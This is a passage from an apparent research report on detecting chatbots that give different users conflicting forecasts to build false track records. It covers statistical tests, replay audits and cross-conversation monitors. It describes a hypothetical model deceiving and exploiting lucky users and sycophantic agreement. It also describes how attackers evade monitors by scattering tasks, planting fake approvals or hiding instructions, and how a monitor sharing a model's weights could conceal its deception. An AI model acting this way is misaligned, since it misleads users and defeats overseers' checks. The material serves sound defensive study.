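An investigator examining a chatbot's forecasts would also have less evidence than in a trading case. A broker independently records the price, quantity and time of each share purchase, and losing trades have to end up in somebody's account. A chatbot's wrong forecast may cost nobody any money, and the user may never mention it again. Even if the conversation is saved, the forecast may be too vague to establish what was supposed to happen, or by when. The SEC could calculate a first-day return for every trade in the Welhouse case, but no equivalent figure exists for a forecast such as "the bank is leaning towards a cut".

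The provider is in a similar position to the broker because it can see conversations with many customers. It may have better evidence than investigators of phone tipsters did, because its logs can preserve the exact words each user read. But if the provider's own model produced the false record, the provider would have a reason to keep that evidence private, whereas a broker that reports a cherry-picking adviser is reporting someone else's misconduct.

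## Statistical tests on claims pooled from many users

An analyst with all of a provider's conversations could run several tests for a false track record, but would first have to turn the conversations into a list of claims.

### Turning conversations into scoreable claims

Ana's entry in such a list might record that on Monday the chatbot gave a 95% chance that the central bank would cut its interest rate on Thursday, and that the bank did cut it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, gives each question an exact event, a date and a source that will settle it. Ordinary chat rarely supplies all three. If a user asks "Will rates come down?" and the chatbot answers "Yes, soon", the analyst has to decide which rate was meant and what counts as "soon", preferably before looking up the result.

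Even finding the claims is difficult. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to extract factual claims from 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations with two published methods. One method produced 31,108 claims and the other 90,797, so an error rate per thousand claims would mean little unless the analyst used the same method throughout. Even in creative writing, 41% to 58% of the chatbot's messages contained a claim worth checking, depending on the method.

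The next step is to find out which claims came true. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three AI agents settled 1,499 forecasting questions and disagreed about 131 of them, or 9%. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 12 as too ambiguous or flawed to settle. Those questions were written to be scored, so claims from everyday chat would probably cause more disagreement.

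The analyst should record the confidence shown to the user, because other measures can move in the opposite direction. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that as a user kept talking, a small model's stated confidence fell, while the probability it assigned to its own wording often rose. The list should also include every version of a forecast, since models change their answers mid-conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that when a model's confidence rose after a follow-up message, its answer had changed from right to wrong in about 24% of cases.

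Hedged claims are the hardest to score because they don't include a probability. The analyst could score "leaning towards a cut" as 55%, then as 80%, and see whether the conclusion changes. Leaving hedged claims out would be a mistake, because a system could then avoid scrutiny by hedging everything.

The follow-up messages may be more useful than the hedge. If the chatbot tells users "As I said" just as often after a hold as after a cut, it is taking credit for forecasts that favoured neither outcome. The analyst can count those messages without assigning any probabilities.

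### How far the answers differ

Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If n users hear forecasts p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ of the same event, with an average of p̄, and the outcome is o, the error in user i's forecast has two parts:

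pᵢ − o = (p̄ − o) + (pᵢ − p̄)

Squaring this gives (p̄ − o)² + (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(p̄ − o)(pᵢ − p̄). The last term disappears when the analyst averages over all the users, because differences from an average always cancel out. That leaves

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The average Brier score is the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. For a given average forecast, giving users different forecasts can only worsen the score.

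If half the users hear 90% and half hear 10%, the average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The variance of the forecasts adds 0.4², or 0.16, for a total of 0.41. Telling everyone 50% would have scored 0.25. No single user can work out the extra 0.16, because it depends on what the others heard.

The calculation also detects differences in confidence that a search for contradictions would miss. The chatbot told Ana the chance of a cut was 95% and told Ben it was 55%. Both answers make a cut more likely than not, but their variance is 0.04. By comparison, when Fezzi repeated identical questions about drug trials, the typical standard deviation was 2 percentage points, a variance of 0.0004.

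A large variance shows that users heard different things and that this made the forecasts less accurate overall, but it doesn't show why they heard different things.

### Why one user's record is not enough

A user could record every forecast and check whether the source is calibrated, meaning that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Ten or twenty forecasts are too few for this check. In a split-prediction scheme, a surviving user would find that everything the source called 90% likely had happened, and might conclude that the source was underconfident.

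Even an endless calibrated record wouldn't prove that the source could tell which events would happen. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives the general rule that the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement. Calibration tests ignore refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast.

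The 50% forecaster was calibrated only because it rained on half the days. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, if they can randomise their forecasts. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make every forecast badly wrong by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry on all other days.

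One way to reduce calibration error is to tally, for each possible forecast from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, whether it has rained more or less often than that forecast implied. It can't rain too rarely for a forecast of 0%, or too often for a forecast of 100%. So unless some forecast's tally is already balanced, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 41%, where it has rained too often for the lower and too rarely for the higher. The forecaster chooses between them with a weighted coin toss. Rain improves the tally for 41% and worsens it for 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the calibration error shrinks over time to about one point. An opponent can't prevent this without knowing how the coin will land.

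The theorem means that calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, though a chatbot is unlikely to fool anyone this way because it would need a long series of forecasts and prompt news of the results. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a well-informed source can also abuse a calibration test, by telling people less than it knows. If the chance of rain is 80% on half the days and 20% on the others, a forecaster who knows which is which can say 50% every day and still pass.

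Comparing forecasters makes cheating much harder. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) consider two forecasters who repeatedly give different probabilities for the same events, such as 40% and 30%. The events that received that pair of forecasts can't have both frequencies. Their cross-calibration test checks the frequency for every such combination. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant one tested alongside them will fail, except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. If both are ignorant, a stricter version almost always stops both from passing, but it also fails some honest forecasters.

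The analyst could treat the forecasts given to users on a winning streak as one forecaster and the forecasts given to everyone else as another. If the first group is repeatedly told 70% and the second 40% for the same events, at least one group is getting bad forecasts. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) provides statistical tests for limited data and applies them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. However, this comparison can't detect a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong forecasts, because the two groups' forecasts wouldn't differ.

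Finding out which forecaster is better requires the further assumption that one of them is informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* shows that a simple test can then identify the informed one of two experts within a fixed time. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) points out that the result depends on this assumption, and it may be that no instance of a chatbot is informed.

An analyst can also test a single forecaster in a way that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that such a test must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet, such as the answer to "If inflation falls in April, what would you forecast for May?" Few human experts would answer thousands of such questions, but an analyst can put them to fresh instances of a model.

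### Splits that are too even

If 1,000 instances each toss a fair coin to choose between "yes" and "no", the number of users who hear "yes" will average 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. A schemer who divides a mailing list exactly in half will get 500 every time. That is suspicious because the count varies less than it would by chance, whereas most statistical evidence is suspicious because a result is too far from the expected value.

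A chi-square statistic measures how far the splits between "yes" and "no" are from even. For each event, the analyst subtracts 500 from the number of "yes" answers, squares the result and divides by 250, the variance of the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. If the answers behave like independent coin tosses, each event adds about 1 on average, so the total for 20 events should be about 20. If all 20 "yes" counts are within 2 of 500, the total is at most 20 × 4/250, or 0.32. Independent coin tosses give a total below 10.9 only one time in twenty, and the chance of all 20 counts being within 2 of 500 is about one in a billion billion.

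The statistician Ronald Fisher applied this kind of reasoning to Gregor Mendel's pea experiments in 1936. Mendel's counts were so close to his theory that Fisher concluded most of the data "have been falsified". *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2011) offers an explanation without deliberate fraud. According to the summary in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016), Mendel may have run several experiments and reported only those that fitted best. Data from later pea breeders ruled out another suggestion, that peas naturally produce unusually regular ratios, according to the review *Mendel*.

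An analyst has to choose which events to test before looking at how the claims about them split. Mendel may have made the mistake of selecting data after seeing the results. If each of 1,000 claims about an event is equally likely to favour either of two outcomes, the count for each outcome will fall within 2 of 500 for about one event in eight. An analyst with 200 events could therefore pick out the 25 most even splits and appear to have found coordination.

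A chatbot's pooled claims may also be unusually regular without any coordination. Suppose the same 1,000 people ask every month whether share prices will rise. Half are optimists, half are pessimists, and the chatbot agrees with all of them. Its answers will split exactly 500 to 500 each month. Repeating the question without any sign of the user's opinion would reveal that this agreement caused the even split, because the split would disappear.

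The repeats would also show the expected split when the chatbot gives one answer more often. If it answers "yes" 80% of the time, the analyst should compare the "yes" counts from 1,000 answers with 800 and use a variance of 160.

This test would catch a careless operator, but a careful one could easily evade it by varying the group sizes slightly. It would also miss instances that guess independently, because their splits would be random.

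### Replaying a question with one detail changed

In the logs, users whose recent forecasts were all correct might have received bolder new forecasts than other users, but they may also have asked easier questions. The analyst can test whether the run of correct forecasts made the difference by replaying a conversation to a fresh instance with one detail changed. For example, the chatbot's stored memory might record that its last five forecasts for this user were all right in one version and all wrong in the other. A consistent difference between the answers must then come from that record.

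One replay of each version isn't enough, because the answers vary by chance. If a streak raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 90%, about 20 replays of each version are usually enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 of each.

Researchers have mostly used replays to study how answers depend on who is asking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, each time adding a sentence about the user. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. Across the six models, the gap between teenagers and adults ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points.

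The difference isn't necessarily a fault, since American guidelines don't recommend these medicines for minors. Yousefi and colleagues also warn that their invented users differed in several ways at once. One 16-year-old had recently started smoking, while one of the 40-year-olds had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, so the audit can't show that age alone caused the gap. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task identical and changing only the user's stated age, gender and nationality.

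The result also depends on what the analyst compares a user's history with. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models the same 3,298 messages and changed only the text that came before them. A matching profile of the user made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected. A conversation with a different invented person also increased agreement, but a long stretch of neutral analysis slightly reduced it. If the analyst compared a user's full history with no earlier text, some of the difference would come from having any personal conversation at all.

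A model may also have a good reason to change its forecast when a user gives an opinion, because the user might know something it doesn't. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this from flattery by attributing the same opinion to the user, to an unnamed third person or to nobody. If the opinion is useful evidence, it should count equally whoever holds it, so if the model shifts further towards the opinion when it is the user's, the extra shift is deference. One of the paper's tasks was to predict how a conversation would end, which is close to ordinary forecasting.

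The same idea would help with winning streaks. A chatbot that learns it has been right five times might reasonably become more confident. Even neutral-looking feedback can alter confidence. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could remember which words had come from them and which from the user. Telling the models whether each answer was right lowered their confidence overall and weakened the connection between confidence and accuracy. So a change in confidence after a streak isn't good evidence of a scheme. It would be more suspicious if the chatbot began asking the user for money or account access after a streak.

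Chatbots already seem to treat attached users differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave less advice and more warmth to help-seeking users who felt close to it, whereas the companion app Replika gave such users more advice when they were distressed. The study compared groups of users, so the users' own behaviour may explain part of the difference. A replay could settle whether it does.

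Someone then has to judge whether two answers differ in substance. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instructs its AI judge to rate only how far apart the answers are and to ignore possible causes. The cause is determined from the design of the replay and the results from many questions.

Ideally, the analyst runs the replays before the event. Afterwards, the model might find the result through a web search or know it from later training, and telling the model to ignore the result may not work.

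### What happens to the surviving users

To compare users who stayed with everyone else, the analyst has to start with a complete group, such as everyone who received a forecast in January, and include those who later left. The users who stayed may have seen more accurate forecasts than the group as a whole just because disappointed users left, so a gap in accuracy is weak evidence of intent on its own.

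The survivors' next forecasts are more informative. If their accuracy drops to the chatbot's overall rate, the survivors had mostly been lucky. If it stays well above that rate, they probably ask about subjects the chatbot knows well.

If a thousand users ask about the same football match, the data has a thousand rows but only one match result. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time and gives everyone the same answers about 20 matches could easily score 50% or 70% by luck, however many people asked. The analyst therefore has to base the margin of error on the number of events.

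The analyst can also look at what users who saw only correct claims were asked to do. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, 30 of whom have seen only correct tips, and it offers an expensive subscription to 30 of the 1,000. If it chose them at random, about one on average would have seen only correct tips. If all 30 have, the operator is clearly selecting them. It might have an innocent reason, such as offering the subscription to anyone who praises the service, so the analyst would need to read its instructions.

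The combination of results can narrow down the cause:

| Cause | Do answers about the same event differ? | Is the split too even? | What changes the chatbot's behaviour in replays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator divides its customers exactly in half | Yes | Yes | The operator's instructions |
| Instances guess, then exploit lucky users | Yes | No | The user's past results |
| The chatbot agrees with everyone | If users disagree | Sometimes | The user's opinion |
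| Users leave after errors, and nothing else is going on | No | No | Nothing |

Surviving users could have seen unusually good accuracy in all four cases.

### Innocent differences and false alarms

Users get different answers for many ordinary reasons. The provider may be running two versions of a model, or new inflation figures may have come out between Ana's question on Monday and Ben's on Wednesday. Personal context also has a large effect. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 35% of the users' answers to a question about which companies to recommend, compared with 93% when the researchers sent the question directly to the same models with no user history.

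An analyst who took the second figure as normal would find the real users' answers alarmingly varied. Web searches add more variation. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that for the same shopping query, the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's API shared only 12% of the websites they displayed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in test scores. Replays should therefore use the same product the users did.

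To allow for these causes, the analyst can group users who had the same model version, date and search results. The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. If one version gives every user the figure 70% and another gives every user 50%, with equal numbers of users, the total variance is 0.01 and all of it is between the groups.

A difference in what users are told can be deceptive even when its cause is known. If a fraudulent operator's instructions produce the difference, it will seem to disappear when the analyst also groups users by those instructions, because the instructions explain it completely. The analyst should therefore read the instructions themselves.

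Rare events are another case these tests can miss. A chatbot that always says there won't be a major earthquake tomorrow will be right for years without any skill. A schemer could instead choose 100 independent events, each with a 1% chance, and confidently predict each one to a different group of 1,000 people. There is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, and the 1,000 people told about it will then have seen an astonishing prediction come true. The predictions about any one event have zero variance, because everyone in the group was told the same thing. The analyst would have to pool the confident predictions across all 100 events to see that only about 1% came true.

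Running more tests produces more false alarms. If a provider checks 10,000 honest operators with a test that wrongly flags one in twenty, it will flag about 500 of them. If only one operator in 10,000 is dishonest, nearly every flagged operator will be innocent, even if the test catches every dishonest one.

The analyst can keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 operators to about one in twenty by flagging only results that chance would produce less than once in 200,000 tests. The very even splits described earlier would easily meet that threshold, but weaker evidence wouldn't. The analyst could instead use one month's data to choose suspects and test them again on the next month's. If the months are independent, about 25 of the 500 honest operators flagged in the first month would be flagged again in the second, and about one would be flagged a third time. An operator that kept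 dividing its customers exactly in half would be flagged every month.

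## Monitoring systems that compare conversations

An analyst can test an operator or an event for a false track record once something has drawn attention to it. A provider with millions of conversations a day also needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. Most monitoring software reads one conversation at a time, which isn't enough to find split predictions.

### What a single transcript can show

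Suppose a monitor reads conversations one at a time. In Ana's, the chatbot confidently says the central bank will cut rates, and in Ben's it confidently says the bank will hold them. Before the decision, nobody can say that either answer is wrong. If the bank then cuts rates, Ana's answer looks like a good forecast and Ben's like an ordinary mistake. The monitor could flag every confident forecast, but it would then flag honest ones too. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, because the evidence is the conflict between the two answers, and neither transcript contains it.

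One transcript might still be enough if the operator's instructions or the model's written reasoning revealed the plan, but neither has to.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured this blind spot for another kind of misuse. They built a system that splits a prohibited computer-security task into pieces that look like routine engineering and gives each piece to an AI agent in a separate conversation, as if for a different customer. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's transcript at a time, caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates. It caught essentially all the attacks that split a task within a single conversation.

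### How an online monitor can link accounts

Brown and colleagues then built a cross-conversation monitor, a tool that looks for patterns visible only across several conversations. It runs during the conversations, so it can block a request before the attack is finished.

When a request arrives, a standard monitor first gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on that conversation alone. A second program turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system compares this list with the centre of each cluster of earlier conversations. If one is close enough, the new conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly; otherwise, it starts a new cluster.

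Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. If 100,000 conversations formed 2,000 clusters, the system would make 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

The system keeps a list of each cluster's suspicious conversations, without duplicates, ranked by score. It adds up the highest few scores and runs a more thorough check if the total passes a threshold. Five conversations that each score 0.4 might pass it together, although none would alone. A single request with a high score can also trigger the check, even if its score is too low for an outright refusal.

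For this check, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. Its instructions are to treat a pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and never to obey instructions inside the transcripts, because an attacker might plant them there.

The researchers hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations and repeated the test five times with different harmless ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

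| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Cross-conversation monitor | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | caught 81–87%, with 2.4–3.1% false positives | caught 75%, with 2.7% false positives |
| 100 | caught 65.8%, with 1.47% false positives | caught 55%, with 1.47% false positives |
| 100, with looser thresholds | caught 85%, with 4.3% false positives | caught 85%, with 9.0% false positives |

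The cross-conversation monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. It added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic because so few requests needed the thorough check.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ between rows, but it does show that the task gets harder. To catch about 85% of attacks, the monitor had to refuse more harmless conversations when there were 100 for every harmful one than when there were 10. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them.

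The test attacks were also simulated, so six people spent two months trying to beat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters, which delayed the thorough check. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response, for example by having the monitor consult several related clusters at once. They say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

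### Why it would miss split predictions

The monitor is designed to detect users who spread misuse over many accounts. In a split-prediction scheme, the users are unconnected people asking ordinary questions, and the model or an operator spreads conflicting claims among them. A question like "Will the bank cut rates on Thursday?" should get a suspicion score near zero however many people ask it, so adding up the scores would never trigger the thorough check, even if Ana's and Ben's conversations were in the same cluster.

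*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows that users' questions may reveal little about coordination between accounts. The study tested whether a provider could use only these questions to spot groups of accounts that were secretly copying its model's abilities. One detector caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, while monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. But in these tests the colluding accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

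The main obstacle was that honest users also form groups. Students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, and companies send similar requests from several accounts. Harmless groups running a standard maths test set off one detector in about 80% of weeks. Khilar also points out that a campaign's questions may be indistinguishable from ordinary ones if it passes on real users' requests. A split-prediction scheme is an extreme case, because all its questions are ordinary.

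A monitor therefore has to read the answers, but a similar limit applies there. Suppose that in one week out of ten, an honest chatbot's answers happen to look exactly like those of a split-prediction scheme. A test that catches such a scheme half the time would also raise a false alarm in half of those honest weeks, or 5% of all honest weeks. To keep false alarms to 1%, it could catch the scheme no more than 10% of the time. A better algorithm can't overcome this limit. The monitor would need other evidence that differs between the honest and dishonest cases, such as how the chatbot later treats users who received correct predictions.

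### What would have to change

Nobody appears to have built or tested a cross-conversation monitor for split predictions. The design by Brown and colleagues suggests how one might work, but most of its parts would need to change.

| Step | The monitor by Brown and colleagues | A possible version for split predictions (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Each conversation, scored for suspicion | The model's forecast, with its event, date and confidence |
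| Group | Conversations with similar meanings | Forecasts of the same event |
| Accumulate | The highest suspicion scores | The number of forecasts, their average and their variance |
| Investigate | When several moderate scores add up | When the forecasts vary more than repeated questions would explain |
| Act | Refuse the request at once | Wait for the result, then compare how the model treats users who saw successes and failures |

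Embeddings alone wouldn't group forecasts reliably. "Will the bank cut rates in March?" and "Will the bank cut rates in April?" have similar meanings but are about different events. "Should I fix my mortgage this week?" may depend on the same decision as Ana's question, but it could end up in another cluster. The monitor could use embeddings to find possible matches, then have a language model identify the exact event and date.

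Detecting conflicting answers would then take very little memory. For each event, the monitor needs to store only the number of forecasts, their sum and the sum of their squares. For Ana's 95% and Ben's 55%, the sum is 1.5 and the sum of squares is 1.205, so the variance is 1.205/2 − 0.75² = 0.04. When a third user asks, the monitor updates the three numbers without rereading the first two conversations.

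However, if each user asked about a different event, each group would contain only one forecast, so there would be no variance to measure. The monitor would have to group users by the results they had seen, for example by putting together everyone who had seen five successes and no failures. It could then check whether the chatbot asked this group for money or account access more often than it asked other users.

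*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is a system for detecting misuse spread over several sessions. Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should track what a model has produced, because users can easily disguise their intentions. For each user, the system keeps a checklist across sessions of components that could together make something harmful. Ticked components stay ticked, so harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence, however many there are. The system flags a user who has collected enough components of any one harmful thing.

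A checklist for split predictions might include a confident forecast that came true, a reminder of that success and a request for something valuable. Finding all three wouldn't prove a scheme, because a good adviser might also mention past successes when selling a subscription. The monitor would still need to compare these users with those who had received failed forecasts. It would also have to look for the same pattern across many users, whereas Isak and Dressman designed their checklist to judge one user at a time.

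Waiting for results would slow the monitor, but that might not matter much. Brown and colleagues had to act quickly because a computer attack can succeed within hours. A scheme that makes one forecast a week takes five weeks to produce a run of five, and most of the harm comes when someone exploits the trust. The provider would therefore have time to replay suspicious conversations and have a person review them. It would also have to keep some data for weeks, and Brown and colleagues' experience suggests that old, ambiguous evidence could then cause false alarms.

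*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a model that can read very long texts could find attacks spread across sessions when given every transcript. When each session looked harmless on its own, the model caught about half the share of attacks that it caught in an easier set, even though the whole log fitted comfortably within its limit. The same model did better when a system gave it only the 50 most relevant fragments. Each set had just 54 scenarios and the models all came from one company, so the exact results may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that the monitor should organise the forecasts before a model reads them.

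### What providers do now

Providers already compare conversations for other purposes. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that summarises how people use Claude without anyone reading their chats. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The tool groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. When used for research, Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations and removes summaries that contain private information.

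Anthropic also uses the tool to investigate abuse, and has found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. A provider investigating conflicting forecasts would probably need similar access.

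Clio's usual summaries would probably hide a split prediction. Clio could summarise both Ana's and Ben's conversations as "user asks about interest rates", which leaves out the difference between the assistant's predictions. An investigator would have to ask a more specific question about each conversation, such as "Did the assistant predict a cut, a hold or neither?", and the tool could then count the answers.

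Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only the grouped results. If one conversation in 1,000 was about the central bank's decision, a sample of that size would contain about 250 such conversations, enough to reveal an even split.

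A sample like that would be much worse at following individual users. If it included one conversation in 400, it would have only a 1 in 160,000 chance of including both conversations in a given pair. The pilot also excluded business customers, so it couldn't have detected a scheme run by an operator.

The labels can mislead too. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when a question makes Claude look for a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. For example, it might label a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The original accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour. Asking a narrow question about which outcome the assistant predicted should be more reliable than asking whether it was manipulative, but this would need testing.

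OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct way to examine a model's behaviour. The company takes real conversations, removes the last answer, has a new model write another, and checks the new answers for undesirable behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, its estimates of how often such behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so a model would have trouble behaving well only when tested.

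The same approach could show whether a model gives conflicting forecasts, but OpenAI would have to change how it scores the answers, because it currently judges one reply at a time and a single confident forecast may look fine. OpenAI also removes the identifiers that link conversations to accounts, so it can't track a series of correct forecasts given to one user. It can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

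*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports much rarer behaviour. Anthropic's automated monitoring of the model's coding work found clear attempts to cover up misconduct in fewer than one in a million transcripts. Because a cover-up can be visible within one transcript, this rate doesn't indicate how often a model might mislead users in ways that only comparing conversations would reveal.

Investigators also combine evidence by hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Some prompts looked harmless until investigators found tens of thousands of variations on them. They connected the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Similar clues could expose a tips company that sells its service under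 several names. They would not help if the model itself were running the scheme, because its users would have no such links to each other.

A tutorial from OpenAI shows developers how to look for patterns across many runs of their own AI agents, using an invented example in which agents process orders for electric cars. An automated grader marks each run, and software then groups the problems the grader found to show which ones recur. An operator could adapt this to check its own forecasting service, but the grading step would have to record every forecast, even those in which the grader found no problem.

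As of December 2026, no provider appears to have published a system that compares the forecasts its model gives to different users.

### Privacy and missing conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, money and families, so a monitor that links conversations could do harm even if it worked perfectly. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries of grouped chats can leak such information. They ran a local copy of Clio, a tool that groups and summarises chats, on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted similar chats containing hidden instructions. When Clio grouped these with the target's chat, the instructions could make the summary reveal the target's illness. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the extracted histories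 were almost always correct.

Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its real system, because an outsider wouldn't know when to plant the chats and few of them would be randomly sampled. It also hired a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that researchers, or people they know, might learn about a study in advance and plant chats.

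A monitor for split predictions could avoid much of this risk by reporting only counts. It could record that 510 users were told "cut" and 490 were told "hold", without including details such as someone's illness. Hidden instructions could still make the monitor miscount, and a very small count might identify someone.

Differential privacy protects people more strongly by adding random noise, so that the published result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chatbot conversations. For counts, the strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon. In the standard method, if each user adds at most one to a count, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/epsilon. With an epsilon of 1, that is about 1.4 users, which would barely affect a count of 500. With an epsilon of 0.1, it is about 14 users, so an investigator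 could still see that the answers were split but might not notice that the split was suspiciously even.

Following users from one forecast to the next reveals more about them and needs more noise. A provider could reduce the intrusion by first looking for conflicting forecasts in the counts, and letting authorised staff examine individual histories only if the counts looked suspicious. But this would miss a scheme in which every user asked about a different event, since the counts would look normal.

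The provider may not have all the conversations either. Even in safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues excluded some customers whose contracts say Anthropic won't retain their data. OpenAI's simulations used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. A sample of the remaining users should still reveal the problem if a model treats everyone alike, but a dishonest operator's whole scheme could be missing from the data if the operator has a no-retention contract.

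A monitor could count forecasts as they happen and then discard the conversations, which would still preserve evidence of conflicting answers. But the counts wouldn't show which users had seen only successes, and the customer's contract might forbid even this kind of monitoring. What any monitor can find therefore depends partly on how long providers keep conversations and what the law requires.

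### Cost and reliability

Computing costs are probably not the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000. Extracting exact forecasts could cost more per conversation, but a cheap filter could first remove the many conversations that contain none. Staff time may be harder to reduce. Anthropic says its pilot was slow and took a lot of resources, partly because of legal and privacy reviews.

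A more serious objection is that the monitor may be an AI model, perhaps the same one it watches. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to watch its internal coding agents. A monitor with the same weights as a chatbot may make the same mistakes, and could accept a forecast because it would have made the same one. In the worst case, a model that deceives users might also hide the evidence when acting as the monitor. Anthropic said in an April 2026 risk report that it hoped to improve its safeguards to account for models becoming better at subverting them.

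Attackers can also fool an honest monitor. In tests by Brown and colleagues, some attackers planted fake approvals and monitoring results in their conversations to mislead the model comparing those conversations. The system caught 528 of the 644 sessions that used this trick (82%).

Ordinary software can compare the forecasts by calculating their average and variance, so this step needn't depend on a model's judgement. The provider needs a model mainly to extract the forecasts. It could check the extraction by using models from two different companies and having a person review the cases where they disagree. Both models might still make the same mistake, so people should also label a random sample.

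The provider could test the whole system by adding invented split-prediction schemes to realistic traffic. If it added 300 and the monitor found them all, the provider could be 95% confident that the monitor would miss fewer than about 1% of similar schemes. That figure wouldn't apply to schemes the testers hadn't thought of, or to a model that could recognise the tests. OpenAI's simulations suggest that basing the tests on real conversations would make them harder to recognise.

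## What should be logged and what the law requires

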